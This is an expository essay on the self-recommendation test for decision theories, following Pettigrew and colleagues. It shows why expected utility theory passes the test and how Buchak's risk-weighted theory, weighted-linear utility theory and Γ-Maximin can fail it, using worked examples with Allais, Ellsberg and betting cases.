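In the 2023 draft, the second-order options are whole decision theories instead of picking strategies. When a theory permits more than one option, the theory alone doesn't settle what the person will get, so the draft includes in each second-order state a fact about how the person would break a tie. The 2025 article compares picking strategies directly, so two people who follow the same theory but break ties differently have different strategies.

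### Three verdicts

A picking strategy follows a theory if it never picks an option that the theory forbids. Expected utility theory usually allows only one such strategy, but ties can produce more. If the person were 50% confident of a win, buying and declining at £5 would both have an expected value of 0, so a strategy that follows the theory could do either. More permissive theories can allow many strategies that choose differently.

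In his Oxford lecture, Pettigrew classifies theories by how they treat these strategies. A theory is strongly self-recommending if, when applied to the second-order decision, it permits every picking strategy that follows it. It is weakly self-undermining if it forbids some of them, and strongly self-undermining if it forbids them all.

The lecture explains these definitions in terms of delegation. Someone with a strongly self-recommending theory would be happy for any other follower of it to choose on their behalf. Someone with a weakly self-undermining theory would not want some of its followers to choose for them. Someone with a strongly self-undermining theory would not want any of its followers to do so, even though they would all be following the theory correctly. When a theory permits only one strategy, weak and strong self-undermining are the same.

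Each verdict depends on the person's credences, on their attitude to risk if the theory uses one, and on how likely they think they are to face each problem. A theory may therefore recommend itself to one person but not to another who expects different problems. The other followers in the delegation story must also share the person's credences and attitude to risk. Someone who is 40% confident that Paolini will win has no reason to hand the decision to an expected utility maximizer who is 90% confident.

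### Why expected utility theory passes

Expected utility theory passes whatever the person's credences are and whatever problems they expect. The reason is that the expected utility of a picking strategy breaks up into separate parts, one for each problem. Write μ(d) for the probability of facing problem d, and s(d) for the option that strategy s picks there. With problems d₁ to dₘ,

EU(s) = μ(d₁) × EU(s(d₁)) + μ(d₂) × EU(s(d₂)) + … + μ(dₘ) × EU(s(dₘ)).

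In the example, buying only at £2 is worth 0.5 × (4 − 2) + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

A strategy that follows expected utility theory picks an option with the highest expected utility in every problem, so every term in the sum is as large as it can be, and no other strategy can have a larger total. Expected utility theory therefore permits all the strategies that follow it, which makes it strongly self-recommending.

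The same sum shows that any strategy with a positive probability of departing from expected utility theory does strictly worse than these strategies. Suppose a strategy picks a worse option in some problem that the person has a positive probability of facing. Its term for that problem is then smaller, and no other term can make up the difference, because the others are already at their maximum for a strategy that follows the theory. The same is true of strategies that choose at random. Tossing a coin between tied options leaves the average unchanged, but any chance of picking a worse option lowers it.

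Pettigrew and colleagues also prove this for an infinite range of problems, with an integral in place of the sum. They assume that utilities have upper and lower limits, and that each problem has finitely many options, which guarantees that one of them is best. They also assume that the probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an endless list of non-overlapping possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

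The claim about doing strictly worse depends on that last assumption. Suppose the possible problems are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a bad strategy loses 1/n of a unit in problem n. The person is sure one of these problems will arise but gives each a probability of 0. Only the first 99 problems involve a loss of more than a hundredth of a unit, and together they have a probability of 0, so the average loss is at most a hundredth. The same reasoning works for any positive amount, so the average loss is zero even though the strategy loses something in every problem. Countable additivity excludes this case because it requires the probabilities of the individual problems to add up to 1, and an endless list of zeros adds up to 0.

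The proof also requires act-state independence. At the second level, the "option" is a picking strategy and the "state" includes which problem arises, so adopting a strategy must neither change the chance of facing each problem nor be evidence about it. This condition fails if the bookmaker can tell what people would pay and offers the £2 price only to those who would also buy at £5. Someone who would buy at either price then gets the bet for £2, which is worth 2 to them. Someone who would buy only at £2 is offered the bet at £5, declines it and gets 0. Expected utility theory still says to decline at £5, but anyone choosing a strategy in advance would prefer a strategy of accepting. The 2023 draft leaves open whether causal and evidential decision theory recommend themselves in cases of this kind.

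On the other hand, the problem that arises may be evidence about the first-order state. Suppose the bookmaker raises the price when Paolini looks fit. The person is still 40% confident of a win overall, but would be 10% confident after seeing a price of £2 and 70% after seeing £5. The bet would then be worth £1 when it costs £2, and £7 when it costs £5, so an expected utility maximizer who updates on the price buys only at £5. Before the price is known, that strategy is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (7 − 5) = 1. Buying only at £2, which was the best strategy when the price was not evidence about the result, is now worth −0.5.

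The proof needs only one change to cover such cases. The term for each problem must use the credences the person would have after learning that they faced it, instead of their present credences. The strategies with the highest expected utility are then those that update on the problem before maximizing expected utility.

### A £10 bet at an unknown price

In the lecture's main example, the price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. Suppose someone's credence that Paolini will win is p, so the bet is worth £10p to them. A natural family of picking strategies is to buy whenever the price is below £10q, for some number q between 0 and 1. An expected utility maximizer with credence q would choose this way.

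At a price of t, buying has an expected value of 10p − t. The strategy buys at every price from 0 to 10q, and each small range of prices has a probability of one tenth of its width. The expected value of the strategy is therefore

(1/10) × ∫₀^(10q) (10p − t) dt = (1/10) × (100pq − 50q²) = 10pq − 5q².

The derivative with respect to q is 10p − 10q, which is zero when q = p, and the curve bends downwards, so this is its highest point. The best strategy is to buy exactly when the bet costs less than one thinks it is worth. For a credence of 1/3, some of the values are:

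| Buys below | q | Expected value when p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| £0 (never buys) | 0 | 0 |
| £2 | 1/5 | 0.47 |
| £3.33 | 1/3 | 0.56 |
| £5 | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| £6.67 | 2/3 | 0 |
| £10 (always buys) | 1 | −1.67 |

The expected cost of using the wrong q is 5(p − q)², the difference between 5p², the most that any of these strategies can be expected to earn, and 10pq − 5q². This cost grows with the square of the error, so small errors lose little. Someone who uses 1/2 instead of 1/3 chooses wrongly only when the price is between £3.33 and £5. There is a 1/6 chance of a price in that range, and the average loss when it happens is £0.83, which accounts for the drop of about £0.14.

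Pettigrew gives the credence of 1/3 to a character called Verity, who maximizes expected utility and would happily delegate her decision only to someone who does the same with the same credence. Strictly speaking, she would accept anyone who buys and declines at the same prices, whatever their reasons. They could also do either at exactly £3.33, because she is indifferent at that price and it has probability zero.

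The result also holds beyond bets. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew considers problems with two options and two states, where each of the four utilities is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For each credence from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, the draft plots how well a person with that credence expects to do by maximizing expected utility with various credences. Each curve peaks at the person's own credence.

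### Where the idea came from

Pettigrew's blog post begins by asking readers where the idea has appeared before, since he supposes somebody must have had it already. The 2023 draft gives a history that starts with the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that an expected utility maximizer never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

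The earlier medicine example illustrates Good's result. Without more information, the patient takes Medicine 2, which has an expected value of 6. If a free test revealed the illness for certain, the patient would take Medicine 1 for Illness 1 and Medicine 2 for Illness 2, which raises the expected value to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6. With a test that is right 80% of the time for either illness, the expected value is 8.04. Even a useless test would leave it at 6, because the patient could ignore the result.

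The test result plays the same part here as the decision problem in Pettigrew's proof. The person picks the best option for each way things might turn out, so no other way of choosing can do better on average. The two proofs have similar limits. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), notes that Good's proof assumes a version of decision theory like Savage's, and calls its conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Buchak's theory does not guarantee that conclusion either, which is why Rhoda in the previous section turned down free information and a bonus.

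In 1976, Peter M. Brown used Good's reasoning to compare ways of responding to evidence. Like Good, he assumed that a person knows which decision they will face. Such a person expects to do at least as well by updating in the standard way on what they learn as by responding in any other way. Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), which compares forecasters, drops the assumption that the decision is known in advance.

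Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains why this matters with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she gets −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, she gets −2 with it and 0 without it. She should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5. For this decision, a credence of 0.41 is as useful to her as a credence of 0.99, since both lead her to take it. Her exact credence matters only when she doesn't know which decisions she will face, because each decision may have a different threshold.

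So Levinstein values a credence by how well it can be expected to guide an unknown decision. If the decision is a bet at a random price, with every price equally likely, the result is the Brier score, a standard measure of a forecaster's inaccuracy. It is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The £10 bet has the same structure. Averaged over the possible prices, buying below 10q earns 5 − 5(1 − q)² if Paolini wins and −5q² if she loses. Apart from the constant 5 in the first result, which is the same for every strategy, each result is minus five times the Brier score of a credence of q.

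Levinstein and Schervish use the unknown decision to judge credences, holding expected utility theory fixed. Pettigrew instead holds the credences fixed and judges the decision theory, so he can no longer use expected utility theory as the standard.

The philosopher David Lewis had met that difficulty in a different field. *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) asks how to choose an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence fix one's degrees of belief. Estimating which method is most accurate, the natural way to choose, already requires an inductive method. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since a reader would have to trust one of them before using its rankings to decide which to trust.

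Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He argues that nobody should rely on a method that is not immodest. Suppose the magazine *Consumer Bulletin* rated its rival *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself not acceptable. Then "you could not possibly trust Consumer Bulletin completely thereafter", because trusting it would mean taking its advice and switching. Pettigrew and colleagues quote this comparison to show what is odd about a decision theory that forbids people to choose as it recommends.

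### Why passing is not enough

Lewis did not think that immodesty was a good reason to trust a method, because it is "too easy to come by". He borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who, when asked whether crystal-gazing is reliable, replies that she has consulted her crystal ball and the answer was yes.

Lewis's own calculations produced a more worrying example, from a family of methods that predict the next observation by adding imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones. If the first ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls is red, adding one imaginary observation of each colour gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is red. Adding none gives a probability of 1, so someone using that method becomes certain about the next ball after seeing only one. By Lewis's calculation, this is the only immodest method in the family when the evidence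 is a single observation. A critic soon disputed the equations, but the method would be no more reasonable if others in the family were immodest too.

Bad decision theories that pass are just as easy to find. Pettigrew's example is the useless theory that permits every option in every problem. When applied to the second-order decision, it permits every picking strategy, including all those that follow it, so it is strongly self-recommending. The more a theory permits, the less likely it is to forbid itself, so a pass is more impressive for a strict theory like expected utility theory, which normally permits only one option.

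But a strict theory can pass and still be terrible. One example is the rule of always picking an option with the *lowest* expected utility. The proof for expected utility theory also works in reverse. A person who picks the worst option in every problem makes every term in the sum as small as possible, and so gets the lowest possible total. By the rule's own standard, that is the right strategy, so the rule is strongly self-recommending. In the £2 and £5 example, a person following the rule would buy only at £5, which is the worst strategy in the table.

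Expected utility theory can also recommend itself to people with absurd credences. Someone who is 99% confident, for no good reason, that Paolini will win expects to earn about £4.90 by buying the £10 bet at any price below £9.90, and thinks no other strategy would do better. Verity, whose credence is 1/3, would expect the same strategy to lose about £1.60.

The test can only reveal a conflict between what a theory recommends in particular problems and what it recommends for the choice of a strategy. A theory that is wrong in the same way at both levels passes. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore use the test only to rule out theories. Choosing among the rest requires other grounds, as Lewis said of immodest methods.

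## Why theories that allow for risk aversion fail the test

Expected utility theory recommends itself because it values a picking strategy as an average of the values of its separate picks. Theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes don't average this way, and Pettigrew and colleagues show that these theories can forbid the same picks they require. Their argument starts with the pair of choices that led many people to take such theories seriously.

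### The Allais choices

Someone will draw one of 100 lottery tickets at random. The first choice is between 1A and 1B, and the second is between 2A and 2B.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

People with the Allais preferences choose 1A and 2B. Option 1A makes them millionaires for certain, and they would rather not risk that for a one-in-ten chance of £5m. In the second choice they will probably get nothing whichever option they choose, so they may as well accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

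Neither choosing 1A nor choosing 2B conflicts with expected utility theory on its own. Let winning nothing have utility 0, £1m have utility 1 and £5m have utility u. In each pair of options, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both, so only the first 11 tickets matter. Expected utility theory favours 1A if 0.11 is greater than 0.10u, so if u is below 1.1. It favours 2B if u is above 1.1. A person could have either utility but not both, so the conflict arises only when the same person chooses both 1A and 2B.

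Buchak's theory can permit both choices. In Briggs's example, Rhoda has r(p) = p² and values £5m at 2. She prefers 1A to 1B, and she prefers 2B, worth 0.02 to her, to 2A, worth 0.0121.

Another reason for wanting such a theory doesn't depend on Allais. Expected utility theory has to explain all caution about money by the utilities of different sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem, published by the economist Matthew Rabin in 2000, about someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor they were. If they maximize expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. That would be absurd, even though refusing the first bet seems sensible enough.

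Some defenders of expected utility theory instead redescribe the prizes, for instance by including in them the regret of drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million. Their theory is still expected utility theory, so it recommends itself.

Philosophers also dispute whether Buchak's theory delivers the Allais preferences. The table treats £1m as a final result with a fixed utility, although a life with £1m can go well or badly. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that the theory should apply to a description of the world that includes this uncertainty. They find that, on one natural way of setting this up, the version in Buchak's book is risk-seeking in the Allais case instead of risk-averse. Buchak replied in the same issue of the journal. If Thoma and Weisberg are right, the theory loses much of its appeal, but it is no better at recommending itself, since the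 argument below also works for other preferences.

### Safe and Risky

Suppose a person thinks a certain company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust, and is offered a choice between two investments. Safe pays £1m whatever happens to the company. Risky pays £5m if the company survives and nothing if it goes bust. Someone with Rhoda's risk function and utilities would take Risky, just as Rhoda would gamble after learning that the winning ticket was among the 11.

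Now suppose they don't yet know whether they will get this choice. They think there is an 11% chance that they will, and otherwise they will receive £1m. They have to tell a stockbroker in advance which investment to pick if they get the choice.

| Instruction | Choice arises, company goes bust (0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01) | Choice arises, company survives (0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10) | Choice does not arise (0.89) |
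|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Pick Risky | £0 | £5m | £1m |

The prizes and probabilities are the same as in the choice between 1A and 1B. Telling the broker to pick Safe is therefore worth 1, and telling the broker to pick Risky is worth 0.9901, so the theory requires the first instruction. But if the person faced the choice themselves, the theory would require them to take Risky. The theory forbids the only strategy that follows it here, so it is strongly self-undermining. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose Risky in both cases.

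This argument assumes that a theory's advice depends only on the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes, not on whether an option is an investment or an instruction to a broker. Pettigrew and colleagues call such theories "structural". Buchak's theory, as they understand it, is structural because its formula uses nothing else about the options.

Other theories permit the Allais preferences but favour Safe when the person faces the choice directly. To test these theories, Pettigrew and colleagues change the case so that the person gets nothing, instead of £1m, if the choice doesn't arise. The two possible instructions to the broker then match 2A and 2B. Someone with the Allais preferences must therefore tell the broker to pick Risky, although they would pick Safe themselves.

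Weighted-linear utility theory can fail in this second way. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend it as an improvement on both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory. They object, among other things, that neither of those theories lets a person's attitude to risk change with the stakes, as when someone is relaxed about small change but careful with millions. Weighted-linear utility theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight that depends on how good the outcome is. It then rescales these adjusted probabilities so that they add up to 1 and uses them to calculate the average utility.

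As an example, give nothing a weight of 3 and both prizes a weight of 1, and let £5m have a utility of 1.2. The theory then gives these values:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | certain | 1 |
| Risky | (10 × 1.2) / (1 × 3 + 10) | 0.923 |
| 1A | certain | 1 |
| 1B | (10 × 1.2 + 89 × 1) / (1 × 3 + 10 + 89) | 0.990 |
| 2A | (11 × 1) / (11 + 89 × 3) | 0.040 |
| 2B | (10 × 1.2) / (10 + 90 × 3) | 0.043 |

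This person has both of the Allais preferences, and would take Safe if they faced the choice. But if they expect to get nothing when the choice doesn't arise, the theory requires them to tell the broker to pick Risky. Pettigrew's lecture therefore lists weighted-linear utility theory as sometimes strongly self-undermining.

The first version of the example can't show that this theory fails the test. Williamson and Bottomley's main objection to Buchak is that her theory violates a principle called Betweenness, which requires a person who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to randomizing between them. In its usual full form, the principle also ranks a mixture of a better and a worse option between the two. In the first version, the person gets £1m for certain if the choice doesn't arise, which is what Safe pays. Telling the broker to pick Risky is therefore a mixture of Risky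 and Safe, and Betweenness ranks it below Safe whenever Risky is worse than Safe. In the second version, both options are mixed with a third prospect, getting nothing, and Betweenness doesn't cover such mixtures.

### When the theory is indifferent

A theory could also be indifferent between Safe and Risky. Both instructions would then follow the theory, and the theory would forbid only one of them, which makes it weakly self-undermining. Pettigrew and colleagues turn this into a strong failure by adding a small bonus to Risky. The person then strictly prefers Risky when they face the choice, but if the bonus is small enough, they still prefer 1A to 1B plus the same bonus.

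For example, someone who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² is indifferent between Safe and Risky if £5m has a utility of 1.21 for them, since (10/11)² × 1.21 = 1. If the bonus raises the utility of Risky's prize to 1.22, Risky is worth about 1.008, so they must take it if offered. But as an instruction to the broker, Risky is worth only 0.99² + 0.1² × 0.22, or about 0.982, compared with 1 for Safe.

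The method assumes that a person without a strict preference between two options is indifferent, so adding any bonus to one would make them prefer it. This is reasonable for theories about risk, which usually rank all the options. But someone who can't rank two options because they don't know the probabilities might still be unable to rank them after a bonus is added to one.

### The link with Independence

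This argument does not depend on Allais's particular prizes. For any two options a₁ and a₂ and any third prospect b, Independence requires a person who prefers a₁ to a₂ also to prefer a gamble that gives a₁ with probability α and b otherwise to one that gives a₂ with probability α and b otherwise. Suppose a theory violates Independence by ranking a₁ above a₂ but reversing the ranking when each is mixed with b in this way.

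Such a mixture is usually treated as a gamble, but it can also describe what a person gets from a picking strategy if they have an α chance of facing a choice between a₁ and a₂ and will otherwise get b. The theory requires them to pick a₁ if the choice arises, but it ranks the strategy of picking a₁ below the strategy of picking a₂. So for every such reversal, there is a set of expectations under which the theory forbids the strategy of making the picks it requires. The Allais preferences must contain at least one such reversal, since they rank the Safe and Risky mixtures in opposite orders when b changes from £1m to nothing.

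Some theories violate Independence less severely, ranking a₁ above a₂ but ranking the two equally once b is mixed in. Pettigrew and colleagues deal with this by adding a bonus to a₂ that is too small to make it better than a₁ but large enough to break the tie between the mixtures. This works only if a small bonus changes the theory's ranking of the mixtures, and under Maximin it doesn't always. Maximin ranks Safe above Risky, but if the person gets nothing when the choice doesn't arise, both instructions have a worst outcome of nothing, even with a bonus on Risky. Maximin then ranks the instructions equally and permits the instruction to choose Safe. So the argument fails against Maximin, the most cautious theory, though it works against less cautious ones.

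Defenders of risk-sensitive theories already reject Independence, and might see the argument as just another example of it. But their usual reason for rejecting it is harder to apply here. The reason is that adding b changes a gamble as a whole, for instance by making a million certain when it would otherwise be unlikely. An instruction to a broker, however, takes effect only if the choice arises, and in that case the person can no longer get b. Defenders have to explain why b should still determine what the broker does.

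### How pooling changes the weights

The first version of the argument, in *Self-recommending decision theories*, shows more directly how Buchak's theory conflicts with itself. In the example, a person with r(p) = p² will face one of two equally likely problems, and the world is in one of two equally likely states.

| Problem | Option | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
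| First | K | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First | L | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Second | M | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second | N | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

The theory requires K in the first problem and M in the second. Before the person knows which problem they will face, each strategy has four equally likely results.

| Strategy | Results, worst to best | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| L and N | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 5.125 |
| K and N | 3, 6, 7, 9 | 5.0625 |
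| K and M | 3, 4, 6, 19 | 4.875 |
| L and M | 2, 4, 8, 19 | 4.8125 |

In both problems, the best strategy picks the opposite of what the theory requires. When a problem has two equally likely results, this person gives the worse one a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4. With four equally likely results, the weights from worst to best are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. If the theory averaged over the two problems, as expected utility theory does, M's result of 19 would keep half its original weight, or 1/8. But 19 is the best of the strategy's four results, so it gets only 1/16. L's result of 8 is the second best, so it gets 3/16 instead of 1/8.

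In Buchak's theory, the weight a result gets depends on what else might have happened. When a person is unsure which decision problem they will face, the possible results of the other problems affect these weights and can change which option looks best.

### Results for wider ranges of problems

The examples so far use carefully chosen problems and probabilities that a follower of Buchak's theory may never expect to face. It matters more whether the theory recommends itself to someone who might face a broad range of problems.

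Pettigrew and colleagues have calculated many cases but have no general theorem. Each case has two states, two options and a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ, where an exponent k above 1 makes a person risk-averse and one below 1 makes them risk-seeking. They tried credences from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and exponents from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, leaving out the neutral value of 1. The person doesn't know any of the four utilities and treats them as independent draws from the same beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Pettigrew and colleagues used 25 beta distributions, including one that spreads probability evenly and others that concentrate it near the top, the middle or the bottom of that range.

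That makes 3,375 combinations, and the theory does not recommend itself in any of them. In each case the person would do better, by their own standard, to follow Buchak's theory with the same credences and a different exponent.

Earlier calculations suggest which exponents people would choose instead. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew uses a credence of 0.3 and draws each utility uniformly from between 0 and 1.

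| Person's exponent | Exponents they rank above their own | Do they rank neutrality above their own? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | between 1.2 and 2 | No |
| 1.5 | between 1.05 and 1.5 | No |
| 0.7 | between 0.7 and 1.03 | Yes |
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1.1 | Yes |

All four people would prefer to be closer to risk-neutral. But the risk-averse ones would not switch all the way to expected utility theory, so these results don't show that a cautious person should become an expected utility maximizer. Someone who made a smaller change and kept following the theory would have to keep changing their attitude to risk. In the calculations for the 2022 post, which used whole-number utilities from 0 to 22 and a credence of 1/2, someone with an exponent of 2 judges 1.5 to be better, someone with 1.5 judges 1.4 to be better, and so on down to 1.1.

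Pettigrew conjectured in the post that anyone with a risk-averse function would rank some less risk-averse function above their own. The draft supports this with a second family of risk functions, pⁿ/(pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ), applied to a bet at an unknown price. People with n = 0.5, 2 or 3 prefer a value closer to the neutral n = 1. But in another of the draft's results, which holds for several distributions of the price, a person with a credence of 0.3 and the risk function p² would do better, by their own standard, with the more cautious p^2.1.

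Some risk function other than the neutral one might still pass for a broad range of problems. Pettigrew points out that this would narrow Buchak's theory without refuting it, since the theory could be restricted to the functions that pass. But a defender who restricted it this way would have to give up the idea that people may choose their own attitude to risk. The calculations also cover only independent utilities and smooth distributions, and few people's expectations about their future choices are that simple.

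### The £10 bet for a risk-averse buyer

The lecture considers a £10 bet on Paolini, offered at a price equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. Verity still has a credence of 1/3, but this time she follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². Buying the bet at price t is worth −t + (1/3)² × 10 to her, so she buys at any price up to £10/9, or about £1.11.

To judge this strategy, consider any strategy of buying at prices up to some limit c. It leads to a purchase with probability c/10, and to a winning bet with probability c/30. The risk-weighted value adds up each bit of possible gain, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. The gains come to (10 − c) × (c/30)² + c³/2,700. Subtracting the weighted losses, which come to c²/15 − c³/675, gives

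value of buying up to c = −c²/18 + c³/1,350.

The table compares these values with the ones an expected utility maximizer with the same credence would calculate.

| Buys at prices up to | Value with r(p) = p² | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| £0 (never buys) | 0 | 0 |
| £0.50 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| £1.11 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| £2 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| £3.33 | −0.59 | 0.56 |

At her own limit of £1.11, the gains are worth about 0.013 and the losses about 0.080, so the strategy is worth −0.068 and she would rather never buy. The formula is negative for every limit from just above £0 up to £10, so none of these limits looks worthwhile to her in advance. But if someone offered her the bet at 50p, she would value it at 0.61, and her theory would require her to take it.

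The reversal comes from squaring small probabilities. Once Verity knows the price, she has a 1/3 chance of winning and gives it a weight of 1/9, a third of the probability. Before she knows the price, the chance that she will buy and win is only 1/27, and its weight is 1/729, a twenty-seventh of the probability. Her chance of losing money is also smaller before she knows the price, 2/27 instead of 2/3, but its weight is almost twice the probability instead of 4/3 of it.

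Here Verity wants to be more cautious. With the same credence and a risk function of pᵏ, a person buys at any price up to 10/3ᵏ pounds. Raising k always lowers this limit but never to zero, so for any k Verity considers, she would prefer a higher one.

With other credences, she would instead like to be less cautious. If she is 80% confident that Paolini will win, she buys at prices up to £6.40, but the best strategy by her own standard is to buy at prices up to £7.10.

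The lecture states that anyone who follows Buchak's theory with a risk function other than the neutral one would prefer a different credence or risk function here, whatever their credence. But for r(p) = p² there is one exception between 0 and 1, a credence of √3 − 1, or about 0.732. At that credence Verity buys at prices up to £5.36, which is also the best limit by her own standard. No other kind of strategy can do better, because one that bought equally often would have to pay higher prices. Her limit is too high by that standard at a credence of 0.72 and too low at 0.74.

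## How rules for imprecise or unknown probabilities fare

Buchak's theory changes how people use their credences, but it still requires an exact credence in every state, like Verity's 1/3. Other rivals to expected utility theory are meant for people whose evidence doesn't support exact credences.

### Why use a set of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. Someone has watched the first coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses and knows nothing about the second. A credence of 1/2 in heads seems right for both, but it doesn't reflect the difference in evidence. A credal set can reflect it by containing only 1/2 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second. The entry also cites a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a man in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live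 jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see what exact credence anyone ought to have that the next object will be toothpaste.

Defenders of exact credences reply that new evidence, such as another head, would barely change a person's credence about the first coin but could change their credence about the second a lot. That is true, but it doesn't explain why someone might prefer to bet on the first coin, since the two bets have the same expected utility.

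In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn for which many people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize if the next ball is red than if it is black, but would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet whose chances they know. For an expected utility maximizer, the first preference requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires the opposite, because yellow wins under both bets.

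The natural credal set for the urn contains every probability function that gives red 1/3, black some value x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. Whether the Ellsberg preferences call for such a set is disputed. The entry cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who attribute the preferences to a habit of suspicion from real life, where people who offer bets often know something about the odds.

### Three rules for credal sets

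A credal set gives each option a range of expected utilities, so a person also needs a rule for choosing. Here, C is the credal set and EUₚ(a) is the expected utility of option a according to the probability function p.

Γ-Maximin (the Γ stands for the set of functions) applies Maximin to expected utilities. It permits an option if no other option has a higher minimum:

min EUₚ(a) ≥ min EUₚ(b) for every option b, where each minimum is taken over all p in C.

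E-Admissibility permits an option if it is best according to at least one function in the set:

(∃p ∈ C)(∀b) EUₚ(a) ≥ EUₚ(b).

Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative is better according to every function:

(∀b)(∃p ∈ C) EUₚ(a) ≥ EUₚ(b).

The formulas for E-Admissibility and Maximality differ only in the order of the quantifiers. E-Admissibility permits an option if a single probability function ranks it at least as high as every rival, whereas Maximality allows a different function for each rival. Maximality therefore permits everything that E-Admissibility permits and sometimes more, although the two always agree when there are only two options.

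Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes these rules with a problem in which the agent can take one of two gambles on a hypothesis or refuse both. The credal set contains every probability for the hypothesis from 0 to 1.

| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 55 | −45 |
| Second gamble | −45 | 55 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Refusing is better than the first gamble if the hypothesis has a probability below 0.45, and better than the second if the probability is above 0.55. Maximality therefore permits refusing. E-Admissibility forbids it, because no probability makes refusing better than both gambles. Γ-Maximin requires it, because each gamble has an expected utility of −45 under some probability function.

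Levi thinks E-Admissibility gives the right answer here. If the gambles paid 45 and −55 instead, refusing would be the best option for any probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Maximality permits refusing in both versions, so it doesn't distinguish between them in a way that Levi considers important.

### The Ellsberg choices as a strategy

Pettigrew and colleagues use the urn to show that Γ-Maximin can forbid the same choices it recommends. They add £1 to the less popular bet in each pair, since people with Ellsberg's preferences would presumably pay a little to get the bet they prefer. A pound is again one unit of utility.

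| | Red (1/3) | Black (x) | Yellow (2/3 − x) | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1F | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2E | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| 2F | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Γ-Maximin requires 1E in the first problem and 2F in the second. Now suppose the person will face only one of the problems and considers them equally likely. The next table shows each strategy's average result over the two problems for each colour.

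| Picking strategy | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1E and 2F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1F and 2E | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1E and 2E | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |
| 1F and 2F | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |

The strategy that Γ-Maximin requires averages £5 whatever ball comes out, and the opposite strategy averages £6. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the only strategy that follows it, so it is strongly self-undermining here. A bonus of a penny instead of £1 would have the same effect.

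The £6 strategy does not dominate the £5 strategy. If the first problem arises and the ball is red, 1E pays £10 and 1F pays £1. The £6 strategy is better only on average across the two problems, so its advantage depends on how likely each problem is. With these prizes, Γ-Maximin forbids the choices it makes in the separate problems whenever the first problem has a probability between 0.35 and 0.65. But if the person had no idea which problem to expect, and their credal set contained every probability from 0 to 1 for the first problem, Γ-Maximin would permit those choices.

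### Γ-Maximin over a wider range of problems

Pettigrew and colleagues give a more general result in reply to a defender's possible objection that few people will ever face these two problems with these chances. The result assumes that the person has exact probabilities for which problem will arise, and that the problem is independent of the state. It also assumes that, whatever probability function one uses for the states, there is no chance of a problem in which two options tie for the highest expected utility. For each probability function, the available strategies must include one that maximizes expected utility. The credal set should also have no gaps.

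Under these conditions, Γ-Maximin permits a strategy only if it is certain to maximize expected utility according to a single function in the credal set. The proof uses a theorem by Abraham Wald. If a strategy doesn't maximize expected utility for any probability function, some other strategy has a higher average utility in every state, and so a higher expected utility according to every function in the set.

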